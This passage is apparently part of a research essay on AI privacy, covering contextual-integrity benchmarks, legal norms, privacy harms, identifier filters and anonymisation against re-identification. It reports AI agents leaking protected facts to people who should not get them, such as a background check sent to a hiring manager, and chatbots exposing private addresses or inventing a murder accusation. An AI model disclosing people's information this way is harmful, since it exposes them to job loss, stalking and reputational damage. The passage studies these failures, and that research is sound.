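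ConfAIde, which Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues released in 2023, presents models with short scenarios in tiers, from simple to detailed. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), its main finding was that models' judgements moved further from people's as the scenarios became more detailed. Yijia Shao and colleagues' PrivacyLens (2024) expands a privacy norm into a story and then into a record of an AI agent at work, such as one that has read a user's messages and has to write an email. The researchers could then both ask a model whether a disclosure was acceptable and see what it wrote. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) reports that models disclosed information in practice despite stating the right norm when asked.

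Other researchers took their norms from law. In *Privacy Checklist*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn the whole of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, into a structured set of rules that a model can use to judge a case. The set contains 230 norms that permit a flow and 31 that forbid one.

The much larger follow-up, *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025), contains 6,351 cases under HIPAA, the GDPR, the EU's AI Act and various US laws. Models had to decide whether the law permitted the flow, prohibited it or didn't apply. The benchmark also includes 147,840 multiple-choice questions on the flow's parameters, such as who the recipient was. Models answered about 90 percent of the easy questions correctly and about 60 percent of the hard ones, in which the wrong options closely resembled the right one.

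DeepSeek-R1 answered the legal question correctly in 91 percent of GDPR cases, 89 percent of HIPAA cases, 73 percent of AI Act cases and 65 percent of American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) cases, which involve many different US laws. Giving models the correct parameters improved their accuracy, most on the HIPAA and ACLU cases, and adding the relevant legal text improved it further. This is decent evidence that the parameters contain information that models fail to extract on their own.

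The GDPR score probably overstates the models' ability. All the real GDPR court cases in the collection involve prohibited flows, while the examples of permitted flows come from company privacy policies and invented stories. A model could therefore score well by recognising the type of document. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are much stronger.

### Memory and agents

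An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may hold personal details that are essential for one task and improper to share in another, a problem that a single scenario can't show. To test for it, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, invented users with more than 100 personal attributes each and gave models tasks to do for them. One task, described in *Privacy Collapse* (2026), is applying for a bank loan, where the user's medical history counts as inappropriate to share. The best models of the time had violation rates of up to 69 percent, measured across attributes.

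Small leaks also accumulate across tasks. When *It Takes Two* (2026) ran the test on a small Qwen3 model, about 26 percent of attributes had leaked improperly at least once by the forty-eighth task. Training the model to separate necessary from improper disclosures kept the figure below 5 percent, so much of the failure seems correctable. However, *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that the test's released data lack many of their labels and that some of the stored memories make no sense on their own.

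The most demanding recent test, *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gave twelve agents 936 tasks across eleven real applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. For each task, the paper specified which facts the agent needed and which it should not pass to particular people. In one task, a human resources employee asked for an update on a job candidate. An agent running GPT-6 Astra found the candidate's background check in the files and sent sensitive details from it to the hiring manager, who didn't need them.

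The table shows six of the twelve agents. A leak means that at least one protected fact reached someone it shouldn't have.

| Model and agent software | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak, any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
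| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

The agent that leaked most completed 99 percent of its tasks, so skill at the task doesn't prevent leaks. The same model also leaked at different rates in different software.

The comparison between agents is more informative than the rates themselves, which don't estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues phrased the instructions to tempt agents into saying too much, for instance by asking for a briefing that readers could follow without other documents. They then kept only the tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked.

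On average, the agents leaked credit card details in 17.1 percent of cases and Social Security numbers in 29.4 percent, but booking details in 76.5 percent and personal preferences in 84.7 percent. The types of information they leaked least often are the ones a detector finds most easily. An identifier filter on their outgoing messages would help prevent the remaining leaks of card numbers but would do little about the much more frequent leaks of preferences.

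Sometimes a flow of information is improper only because of who receives it. *PiSAs* (2026) tested agents that serve several users at once and examined cases where information became visible to the wrong user. More of these cases involved information that was appropriate for the task than information that was not. A list of forbidden types could not have caught the leaks of task-appropriate information.

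### Do these tests measure contextual integrity?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, argue that machine-learning researchers use the theory's terms without much of its substance. They checked nine papers, including ConfAIde, PrivacyLens and the *Privacy Checklist*, against four tenets: privacy is the appropriate flow of information, appropriate flows conform to norms, all five parameters define a flow, and the norms themselves need ethical assessment.

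By one count, seven of the nine papers used all five parameters of contextual integrity. Only one treated privacy as the appropriate flow of information. The others measured things such as leaks of sensitive data or breaches of the law. None met the theory's tenet on norms or assessed whether its own norms were legitimate.

The charge about norms is the most serious because every score depends on them. Some of the papers took their norms from statutes. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that a legal act can still violate privacy, as when someone photographs a stranger on a train. Other papers used surveys, which collect people's preferences, but a norm can be legitimate even when many people dislike it. For example, a doctor's duty to report an infectious disease serves public health even if patients don't want it reported.

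Li, Hu and colleagues accept that law doesn't capture every norm, but argue that unwritten norms are subjective and that law can serve as a minimum. That is a fair defence of the "prohibited" labels but not of the "permitted" ones, because a flow that meets the legal minimum may still be improper. *PrivaCI-Bench* also counts the privacy policies of large technology companies as examples of permitted flows, which is close to the notice-and-choice approach that Nissenbaum rejects.

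*AgentCIScope* came later and uses a more careful method. Before treating a fact as protected, Guo and colleagues required agreement among three roles played by a language model, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. They also had a model check each flow against the text of a law or policy. Requiring agreement should remove many doubtful cases, but three roles played by one model are still a stand-in for a society's norms. The researchers also drew every protected fact from a fixed list of 39 types, so an improper flow of anything else would not count.

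Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also question the experiments. Models may change their answers when a researcher rewords a question or reorders the options, and none of the nine papers checked for this. If a model tends to pick the first option, its answers could look like judgments about privacy when they only reflect the order of the options.

They see some value in the earlier work but suggest that researchers describe it more modestly, for instance as a test of legal compliance inspired by the theory. This seems right. Even a test that doesn't implement the whole theory can show that an agent sends a background check to someone who doesn't need it, but it gives much weaker support to general claims that a model respects privacy.

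### When people disagree about the norm

Even a perfect test of whether information flows properly would depend on norms, and people disagree about those norms. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis (2025) cites studies that link people's privacy expectations to their age, gender, past experience and policy views. Norms also differ between countries and between workplaces. For example, a salary may be secret in one office but common knowledge in another.

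Nissenbaum's theory allows for this, since it ties norms to particular societies and contexts. People also disagree more about some cases than others. Few people anywhere would defend the receptionist who sends Text B, while many would argue over whether a manager may tell a team why a colleague is away. The difficulty is greater for a company that runs one chatbot in a hundred countries, because it must choose whose norms the model follows or find out which norms each user holds. A fixed list of identifiers only appears to avoid this choice, since whoever wrote the list decided which details to protect for everyone.

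Diamantis raises an objection to the second step that is harder to answer. He argues that a judge would have to weigh freedom, efficiency, security, democracy and the purposes of the context with no ranking of these values and no method for combining them. Two honest judges could reach opposite results, and over time the side with better lawyers, usually a company in disputes about data, would tend to win. He concedes that rival theories may do no better, and consent, the most common alternative, already lets companies do nearly anything they disclose. His objection is stronger against using the theory as a rule for courts than against using it to find what a filter has overlooked.

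### Confiding in a chatbot

New technology can create flows of information that have no settled norm. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and no tradition governs what the company running the chatbot may do with that information.

One approach is to compare a new setting with the nearest familiar one. Nissenbaum compared searching the web with doing research in a library, where staff keep readers' records confidential. Diamantis shows that such comparisons are unreliable. His library required his driving licence before giving his son a card, so by the same analogy Google could require identification before every search. Google would also reject the comparison and describe its users as customers, or as an audience for advertisers.

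A user who describes a panic attack to a chatbot might be talking to something like a therapist, a friend, a search engine or a company's help desk, and each has different norms. A therapist is not allowed to repeat the conversation, while a help desk may record it for training.

Nissenbaum has since said that an analyst doesn't need a precedent, and that it can be enough to map the five parameters and then consider interests, values and purposes. In the panic attack example, the sender and subject are the user, the recipient is the chatbot's provider, the information concerns mental health, and the transmission principle is whatever the provider's terms and settings allow. People who use the chatbot to understand their own condition need to speak openly, and they will hold back if they expect the provider to sell or publish their words, as patients do with an indiscreet doctor. This is a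 clear reason not to sell the conversation to an insurer. The case against training the next model on it is less clear, because training may help other users but carries some risk of memorisation.

Raw data pose a related problem, which Nissenbaum considers one of the deepest for her theory. Norms apply to information that means something to people, such as a diagnosis or a grade. Mouse clicks and GPS coordinates have no such meaning until someone analyses them, so no norm governs their collection, even though analysis can reveal a good deal. Text is less affected because words already have meaning, but people have few norms about remarks such as the "hook turn" complaint that revealed a commuter's city.

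### The pull of existing norms

Contextual integrity begins with a presumption in favour of existing norms. Nissenbaum defends this by arguing that a settled norm usually reflects a compromise between many interests. She acknowledges that some norms survive because they suit the powerful. In many places, for example, it was once respectable for a wife's doctor to report to her husband. The second step is meant to expose such norms, and she hopes it will do so at least as well as any other method.

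Slow change is harder to deal with. If a company makes its practices slightly more intrusive each year, people adjust, and their new expectations become the standard for judging the next change. Diamantis argues that companies could use this deliberately, and that privacy losses would tend to be permanent, because a company that loses a case can return with a modified practice, but if it wins, the intrusive practice becomes normal.

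The same process may happen faster in AI agents. *Got a Secret?* (2026) placed agents in groups and found that those exposed to other agents' disclosures became more likely to treat sensitive details as shareable. An agent that learns what is normal from the messages around it can therefore change its standards within a single deployment. A fixed rule against sending passwords or card numbers doesn't change in this way, which is a good reason to keep an identifier detector running even alongside a model that judges context well.

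## Privacy harm: do identifier flags track it?

A flow of information can break a norm without hurting anyone. If Text B, the message about the harbour pilot's chemotherapy, goes unread in her employer's spam folder, the clinic's receptionist has still betrayed a patient, but the pilot keeps her job. A company that installs a privacy filter mostly wants to prevent harms like the loss of her job. Whether an identifier detector helps depends on how often harmful messages contain identifiers and whether removing them would prevent the harm.

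### Seven kinds of harm

In *Privacy Harms* (2022), Citron and Solove describe harms as injuries, setbacks, losses or impairments to well-being that leave people or society worse off. They cite a test from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, which compares a person's position with what it would have been without the invasion. If the pilot's employer was about to close the pilot station anyway, Text B may cost her no pay, though it could still distress her.

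The two legal scholars sort privacy harms into seven types. The examples below all come from their article.

| Type of harm | Example | Information involved |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | A man buys a woman's work address from a data broker and kills her there | An address |
| Economic | A thief takes out a credit card in someone else's name | Identity details |
| Reputational | A credit agency's records wrongly mark people as potential terrorists | A false label attached to a name |
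| Psychological | Activists post doctors' personal details online, and the doctors fear for their safety | Names and addresses |
| Autonomy | Users of the dating app Grindr stop disclosing their HIV status after learning that it went to analytics firms | A diagnosis |
| Discrimination | An employer denies a promotion because of data from a period-tracking app | Symptoms |
| Relationship | Members of a fertility app can no longer trust each other to keep confidences | Miscarriages, infertility |

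Identifiers are central to the physical and economic examples. The last three examples involve health, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter has no label for any of them. A person can lose a promotion over a symptom only if someone connects it to her, but employers usually know which employee they are reading about.

The autonomy type includes lack of control over one's data and thwarted expectations, so almost any improper flow would count as a harm. That breadth may suit a court deciding whether to hear a case, but it rules out asking whether improper flows lead to harm. To ask that, harm has to mean some loss beyond the breach itself, such as the loss of money, safety, a job, a friendship or peace of mind.

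The typology may also be incomplete. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) points out that such frameworks grew out of US case law, and that people experience privacy harms very differently.

### Broken laws, broken norms and harms

A breach of law, an improper flow of information and a privacy harm can each occur without the other two. US law forbids shops to print more than five digits of a customer's card number on a receipt. Citron and Solove discuss a customer who sued a parking company for printing too many. The court found no sufficient harm, partly because he didn't claim that anyone but his lawyers had seen the receipt. The company broke the law, but it gave the number only to the customer himself, so the flow was proper. Citron and Solove object to the ruling on the grounds that the law exists so that people can throw receipts away without shredding them.

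Someone can also violate a norm without breaking the law or causing harm. Suppose the pilot confides in a friend, who tells his own wife, and she tells no one else. The friend has broken a confidence, but the pilot is no worse off. The friend has probably broken no law either, because the law on breach of confidence mostly covers professional relationships, such as doctor and patient.

Information about a person can harm them even when everyone handles it properly. For example, a woman applies for a mortgage and agrees to a credit check. The lender lawfully receives an accurate record of payments she missed years ago and turns her down because of it, so she loses the house.

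An identifier detector fits the receipt rule best, because the statute specifies which digits to remove. It fits the other two cases poorly, because the friend's remark could refer to the pilot only as "she" and the mortgage lender needs the applicant's name.

### Solove's argument for regulating by harm and risk

Laws such as the GDPR give extra protection to certain categories of data, including health, religion and political opinions. In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) argues that this approach is unworkable because the categories are arbitrary and many have unclear boundaries. Machine learning also lets companies infer protected facts from unprotected data. If the law also protects the data used for those inferences, nearly all personal data becomes sensitive.

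Solove concludes that "nothing meaningful for regulation can be determined solely by looking at the data itself." He wants the law to base its protections on the harm and risk of collecting, using or transferring data. Although he is writing about sensitive categories of data, the argument also applies to identifiers, since the risk from a home address depends on who has it.

One objection is that harm is hard to predict and prove, and much of the evidence for this is in Citron and Solove's own article. If one company improperly passes data to another, the second company might misuse it years later, after the deadline for a lawsuit, or never. A detail that seems trivial may later link two records. Many harms are also small and spread out. One unwanted email is a minor nuisance, but hundreds are a burden, and no single sender caused most of it.

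Courts have struggled with whether a risk of harm counts as an injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the case about false terrorist labels on credit reports, the US Supreme Court held that most of the 8,185 people in the lawsuit had suffered no concrete injury because TransUnion hadn't sent their reports to any business. Another court ruled against a man whose credit report wrongly recorded a bankruptcy because he hadn't yet applied for credit. Citron and Solove compare this approach to waiting until a train has gone over a cliff before acting, and argue that a clear risk of harm should be enough.

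By contrast, Rubinstein and Hartzog (2016) argue in *Anonymization and Risk* that policy for organisations that release data should aim to minimise the risk of re-identification and of revealing sensitive attributes, not to prevent harm. This aim is more practical in one respect, because an expert can test for re-identification before a release, while harm depends on what other people later do with the data.

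These positions are closer than they look, because Solove asks the law to consider risk as well as harm, and a regulator can estimate risk before harm occurs. For example, a regulator can judge that sending chemotherapy records to employers is riskier than sending addresses to couriers before any employee is dismissed. But that estimate depends on who receives the information and how they use it, and a detector has only the text. Developers therefore need some sign in the text that harm is likely, and they have mostly chosen identifiers.

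### A perfect detector in an invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's software is about to send 1,000 messages. An identifier appears in 300 of them, and the company's detector flags exactly those 300. Twenty of the 1,000 messages would harm someone if sent, and eight of those twenty contain an identifier.

| | Would harm someone | Would harm nobody | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
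| Identifier present | 8 | 292 | 300 |
| No identifier | 12 | 688 | 700 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detector flags every message that contains an identifier and no others. As a test for privacy harm, its precision is 8 out of 300, or 2.7 percent, and its recall is 8 out of 20, or 40 percent. Better training can't improve either figure, because the detector already makes no errors at the task its developers set.

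Precision is low partly because harm is rare. Even if all 20 harmful messages in the example contained identifiers, precision would be only 6.7 percent. Comparing messages with and without a flag is fairer. The rate of harm is 2.7 percent among flagged messages and 1.7 percent among the rest, so a flag carries only a little information about harm. Eight of the 20 harmful messages contain an identifier, compared with the six or so we would expect if identifiers had nothing to do with harm.

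An average over all identifiers can hide large differences between types. Suppose ten of the 300 flagged messages contain a password or card number, and four of those ten are harmful. A filter for passwords and card numbers alone would have a precision of 40 percent and a recall of 20 percent. Of the other 290 flagged messages, which contain only other identifiers such as names and addresses, four (1.4 percent) are harmful, a lower rate than among messages with no identifier.

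Whether 2.7 percent precision is acceptable depends on how bad the harms are compared with needless masks. If masking always prevents the harm in a flagged message, the company masks 292 messages needlessly to prevent eight harms. That is worth doing if the average harm is more than about 37 times as bad as a needless mask. An emptied savings account easily meets that threshold if a needless mask only makes a summary slightly vaguer, but the answer is less obvious if each needless mask leaves a parcel undelivered.

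Recall is the bigger problem, since the company sends the other 12 harmful messages no matter how easy masking is. But counting harms treats them as equal. If one of the eight messages the filter catches would have led a stalker to someone's door, and the 12 it misses cause mild embarrassment, the filter prevents most of the suffering while catching fewer than half of the cases. It is just as possible that the filter catches the mild cases and misses the serious one.

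### What real data show

To replace these invented numbers, researchers would need real messages labelled for both identifiers and the harm that followed. No public dataset seems to have both labels. Annotators can mark identifiers by reading a message, but harm happens later, often to someone who never learns what caused it. The closest evidence uses sensitivity as a stand-in for harm.

Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, studied WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between GPT models and people who agreed to share them in return for free access. They ran a commercial Microsoft detector on samples of the conversations and had GPT-4 label 5,000 conversations by topic. The detector found personal details in more than 70 percent of queries, although WildChat's curators had already run Presidio on the collection. Almost 15 percent of queries touched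 on a sensitive topic, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that the usual identifier types don't cover.

If these shares hold for the same conversations, at most about a fifth of the flagged queries could involve one of the sensitive topics, even if the detector flagged every query that did. It missed at least one, from a user who asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for a small dose. For topics such as hobbies and fandom, it flagged at most a minority of the conversations.

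Many users asked for fiction, often erotic, and the detector flagged the characters' names. It couldn't tell whether a name belonged to an invented character or a real person, such as the user's neighbour. It also isn't designed to find the sexual preference an erotic story reveals, which is usually what might embarrass the user.

The detector also flagged some dangerous strings by accident. None of the strings it labelled as international bank account numbers were bank account numbers, but most were access tokens for services such as Telegram. A token works like a password, so anyone who found one in the public dataset might have been able to use it. A filter that removed these strings could therefore have prevented harm despite the wrong labels.

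The 15 percent measures how often sensitive topics came up, not how often people were harmed. Mireshghallah and colleagues chose topics that could hurt someone if the wrong audience saw them, but their list includes homework, and one of their examples for politics is a question about how to "take down north korea". They checked 20 positive labels for each topic, and for the topics they kept, an average of 87 percent were correct. They didn't report a similar check for conversations that GPT-4 missed. WildChat may have attracted people who wanted to keep certain requests off their own ChatGPT accounts, which would make sensitive topics more common there than elsewhere.

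Telkamp, Rabier and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Contextually Sensitive Data with AI*, make a comparison closer to the one in the invented example, but with tables instead of messages. They used 66 real tables with 2,061 columns, each labelled for the type of personal detail it held and for whether it was sensitive in that table. A detector that found every column with a listed type, without error, and flagged them all would have a precision of 52.7 percent, so nearly half of the columns it flagged wouldn't be sensitive, such as those containing the names of organisations.

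Its recall would be 100 percent, but this is little evidence about harm, because the test counted a column as "sensitive" only if it could help identify a person. Any other column could not count as a miss. The result does show that a list of types flags too much, even when the aim is only to find identifying data.

The same paper describes how data without personal identifiers can endanger people. A hospital's coordinates are harmless in most places, and patients need them to find it, but in a war zone they can help someone attack it. Telkamp and colleagues had to build synthetic tables to test for risks like this, again because so little labelled data exists.

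In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 90 percent of American adults called their Social Security number very sensitive, compared with 55 percent for their health and medications and 8 percent for their basic shopping habits. This partly supports the usual lists of identifiers. But Kirsten Martin and Helen Nissenbaum found in *Measuring Privacy* (2016) that people's judgements also depend a good deal on who gets the information and what they use it for, which a question about a type of data leaves out.

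People's ratings are also an imperfect guide to harm, because people can only rate what they notice. Wang and Feamster's participants noticed little of what a model could infer.

### Would a filter have stopped it?

Known incidents can help show what an identifier filter would miss, but not how often it would mask something harmless, because harmless messages aren't reported as incidents.

In July 2025, people found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. The users had created a link to share a conversation and ticked a box that let search engines find it, though many probably didn't understand what the box did. Some had written about their sex lives, traumas or family conflicts. OpenAI soon removed the option. A few weeks later, Forbes reported that conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had been exposed in a similar way. They included medical and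 psychological questions and at least one password.

A filter on the shared pages would have removed the password if it had recognised it as a password. It would also have removed names and phone numbers, making it harder for strangers to work out who had written what. But the accounts of trauma would have stayed online, where a relative or colleague might recognise the writer. OpenAI instead removed the option, which protected every kind of information.

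In June 2025, the Guardian reported that a man had asked WhatsApp's AI assistant for a train company's helpline number, and the assistant gave him a private individual's mobile number. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said the number was publicly available online and began with the same five digits as the helpline.

Any decent detector would recognise both the number the assistant gave and the correct one as phone numbers. A filter that blocked both would make the assistant useless for this request. To block only the wrong one, the filter would have to identify whose number it was, which the assistant had got wrong.

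A filter would have done better in a case Futurism reported that December. Its reporters gave Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures, and Grok returned correct, current home addresses for ten of them. An output filter that blocked such addresses would prevent most of the danger and lose little of value, because there is rarely a good reason for a chatbot to tell a stranger where a private person lives. Filtering Grok's training data might not have helped, because the chatbot can also search the web.

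**False accusations.** Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, and included correct details such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. The campaign group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf in March 2025.

The harm to Holmen came from a false statement, and an identifier detector doesn't check whether statements are true. Masking his name in the answer would have helped little, because anyone who asks about him already knows whom the answer describes. Masking it in the question would have worked, since the model can't invent a story about someone whose name it never receives, but then nobody could ask about any named person. OpenAI's blocks on particular names had the same drawback, though only for those names. According to noyb, newer versions of ChatGPT look people up on the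 web and no longer repeat the story about Holmen.

An identifier filter would therefore have clearly prevented the harm in only one of these cases, the home addresses, though it would have reduced the damage from the shared conversations. These cases are too few, and too dependent on what journalists find interesting, to support an estimate of recall.

### The case for removing identifiers

Identifiers are only weakly linked to harm in general, but attackers use them to cause several of the worst harms.

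Identity theft works because organisations treat certain details as proof of who someone is. A lender may compare an applicant's name, date of birth, address and Social Security number with a credit file. If they match, the lender may open an account, even if someone else supplied them. The pilot's chemotherapy is far more private than her Social Security number, but a thief can't use it to open a bank account. The US Federal Trade Commission received more than 1.1 million reports of identity theft in 2024. The damage can be emotional as well as financial. In a US government survey that Citron and Solove cite, 36 percent of victims described their emotional distress as moderate or severe.

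Attackers take over existing accounts in a similar way. A leaked password or access token may work immediately. An attacker who has someone's phone number and other personal details can try to persuade the phone company to move the number to a new SIM card. If that succeeds, the attacker receives the security codes that banks and email providers send by text message and can use them to reset passwords.

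Stalkers also depend on identifiers. In 1989, a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator got her home address from California's motor vehicle records. Ten years later, Liam Youens paid the data broker Docusearch to find out where Amy Boyer worked. The broker hired someone to call Boyer and trick her into revealing her workplace, then gave Youens the address, and he killed her there. New Hampshire's highest court held that brokers and investigators must take reasonable care when they disclose someone's details to a client, because stalking is a foreseeable result.

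Courts are often reluctant to treat publishing a home address as harmful, since addresses are usually available elsewhere. The same objection applies to filters, because masking an address in a chatbot's answer doesn't remove it from a data broker's website. But having to find the broker, pay a fee and perhaps leave a record deters some people, and the broker can refuse others.

The cost argument is strongest for attacks on large collections. If someone steals a million unmasked conversations, a simple program can extract every phone number and card number for almost nothing. If the conversations were effectively masked, the thief would have to work out who wrote each one. Lermen and colleagues paid one to four dollars per attempt for their web agent, so trying this on all million conversations would cost one to four million dollars, and many attempts would fail. Few thieves would bother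 when other stolen databases already contain names. Maier and colleagues' test on the Enron emails supports this, since masking made their linkage attack fail almost every time.

This protection will weaken as AI agents become cheaper, and it was never much use against an attacker who cares about one particular person. For example, a cost of four dollars won't deter a jealous former partner, who may recognise the writer without using an agent.

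Identifier filters are also easier to test than any filter that tries to predict harm. An auditor can plant a hundred card numbers in a set of documents and count how many remain after masking, but has no comparable way to count the future harms a filter prevented. A company can therefore discover that its identifier filter is broken and repair it, as the auditors of the CV tool did.

The case for filters is stronger for some identifiers than others. It is very strong for passwords, access tokens, card numbers and government ID numbers, which strangers can misuse and which rarely need to appear in a prompt. Names are far more common in harmless messages, and removing them mainly slows an attacker down. Home addresses are in between, because couriers and many others need them, but someone dangerous can use an address to find and kill a person. OpenAI's Privacy Filter also detects addresses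 less reliably than most other identifiers. Developers who want to prevent serious harm could probably do more by improving address detection than by adding another type of identifier to the filter.

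## Filters that judge context, and what they cost

Identifier detectors use only the text, but some recent filters also use the question, an instruction, a simulated attacker's guesses, or the roles of the sender and recipient. Nearly all of these depend on a language model, which tends to make them slower than identifier detectors and harder to check.

### Keeping what the question needs

Suppose a warehouse supervisor tells a chatbot about their chronic back pain, their town and their two children, then asks how to be less tired after long shifts. A filter that masks every personal detail would hide the job and the back pain, so the chatbot could give only generic advice. In *CAPID*, Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues (2026) trained small models to mask the town and the children but keep the rest.

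The model reads the text and the question together. It lists the personal details, gives each detail one of 15 types, and labels it 1 if it is needed to answer the question or 0 if not. Software then masks the details labelled 0 and sends the rest of the text to the outside chatbot. The models have 3 or 8 billion parameters, so a company can run them on its own machines.

On 150 Reddit posts, the larger model judged relevance correctly for 80 percent of the details it found, compared with 69 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers also had GPT-4 answer each question twice, once with every detected detail masked and once with only the irrelevant ones masked. As a judge, GPT-4 preferred the second answer 80 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred it 79 percent of the time.

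The model did less well at protection. On the same posts, it found 81 percent of the personal details and correctly labelled 68 percent of the irrelevant ones it found. If it finds irrelevant details as often as relevant ones, it masks only about 55 percent of what the question didn't need (0.81 × 0.68). The relevant details still reach the chatbot's provider, however sensitive they are. If the harbour pilot in Text B asked how to manage night shifts during chemotherapy, the model should keep both her job and her treatment.

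In CAPID's data, health details were relevant to the question 56 percent of the time, names 1 percent, and codes such as ID numbers never. These differences are partly a result of how the researchers built the dataset. They generated each question to depend on two types of detail and left names and codes out of those pairs. The figures are therefore only limited evidence that filters can safely mask names and codes.

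### Rewriting to an instruction

A mask hides a detail completely, even when a vaguer version would be safe and useful. In *Privasis*, Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained small models to follow instructions such as removing a clinic's address while keeping the city. The instruction can name any kind of information, so the developers don't have to fix a list of types in advance.

Training such a model takes many private documents, which nobody can share. The researchers therefore had language models write 1.4 million fictional records, including medical notes, legal papers and text messages. They turned some of these into training examples in four steps:

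1. Split the record into chunks of at most 512 characters.
2. Choose some details to hide, favouring sensitive ones, and mark each for removal or for a vaguer replacement.
3. Find every chunk that mentions a given detail and write one instruction for all of them, so that "March 3rd" becomes "early March" throughout.
4. Edit the chunks and join them up again.

The test counts three kinds of leak. In a direct leak, the detail still appears word for word. In an inference leak, another model guesses it exactly from the edited text. In a proximity leak, the guess from the edited text is at least as close to the truth as a guess from the original. A record passes only if none of the chosen details leaks and the edited text keeps everything the instruction required.

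The 4-billion-parameter model passed on 72.5 percent of records in the standard test, slightly ahead of two much larger OpenAI models, o3 (70.3 percent) and GPT-5 (70.1 percent). On a harder test, it passed on 12.4 percent and GPT-5 on 13.1 percent. Neither test measures how often the model would succeed on ordinary documents, because the standard test contains only records that the researchers' own four-step procedure had edited perfectly, and the harder one contains only records on which that procedure had failed.

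GPT-5 protected 90 percent of the individual details in the standard test, but it protected all of them in only 74 percent of records. The models often left in the exact words they had been told to hide, and these direct leaks made up about 65 percent of the small model's leaks. The models struggled most with names and dates, and an ordinary detector run afterwards could catch many of the direct leaks.

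The person instructing the model also has to know which details could identify someone. If a clerk asks the model to remove names, places and dates from Text B, the model can follow the instruction perfectly and still leave in a description of the only woman in that job, from which her employer could identify her.

### Rewriting against an attacker

A simulated attacker can find clues that nobody thought to list. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a comment whose writer walked over to see the "left shark" after their final exams. The comment names no place, but the left shark was a dancer at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer was probably living there.

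Their method, adversarial anonymisation, uses two models. The first tries to infer facts about the writer, such as age and location. The second receives those guesses and edits the passages that gave the facts away. If tᵢ is the text after i rounds, then

tᵢ₊₁ = M_edit(tᵢ, M_infer(tᵢ))

The loop stops when the first model can no longer infer anything, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The researchers tested adversarial anonymisation on 426 Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 as the final attacker. GPT-4 inferred 87 percent of the facts correctly from the original comments and 66 percent after masking with Microsoft's commercial detector. After three rounds of anonymisation it got 45 percent right, and after five rounds 42 percent. The method worked best on precise facts. GPT-4 named the right city 24.6 percent of the time after ordinary masking but only 1.3 percent after three rounds, while its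 accuracy for countries was still 46 percent.

In a study with 50 participants, 93 percent of the rewritten samples counted as usable replacements in an online conversation, compared with 37 percent of the masked ones. Five rounds of GPT-4 editing without the attacker's guesses protected the text less than two rounds with them.

The method protects only against the kind of attack it simulates. The SPIA benchmark showed that the method can leave other people in a document less protected than the person it targets. Its simulated attacker also does not use web search, which Wen and Li's agents used to name nearly half of the interviewees.

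Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, extended the method to attackers who can search. In their system, AURA, a model first searches the web for whatever might identify the particular interviewee and adds it to a list of eight standard attributes, such as age and location. AURA then runs adversarial anonymisation on the longer list and replaces every passage that changed with a blank. Another model writes several sets of replacements for the blanks and leaves the rest of the interview unchanged. AURA scores each version for what it still reveals and what it has lost, and generally picks the one that reveals least.

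The researchers tested AURA and competing methods on 53 of Anthropic's published interviews, chosen because an earlier attack had found good evidence of who the interviewee was. Three models with web search then tried to identify the interviewees again. To measure usefulness, the researchers paired facts about each person's background with things the person said, and counted how many of the 4,758 pairs a reader could still recover.

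| Method | Identified by GPT-5.1 | Identified by GPT-5.4-mini | Identified by Gemini 3 Flash | Fact pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 of 53 | 40 of 53 | 27 of 53 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight attributes only | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
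| AURA, longer list (Qwen3.5-35B) | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, ε = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Random word replacement, ε = 140 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 59.3% |

Presidio kept nearly all the content, but the attackers identified between half and three quarters of the interviewees. A single rewrite with a detailed prompt protected them little better, perhaps because the prompt also specified what to preserve. When limited to the eight standard attributes, AURA protected people about as well as adversarial anonymisation and kept somewhat more content. Most of its extra protection therefore seems to come from working out what identifies each person.

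The last two rows show a method that uses differential privacy to replace words partly at random. Here ε applies to each word, so these values aren't comparable with ε values for training a model. At ε = 10 the method destroyed everything the researchers wanted to keep, and ε = 140 is so high that the formal guarantee is almost meaningless.

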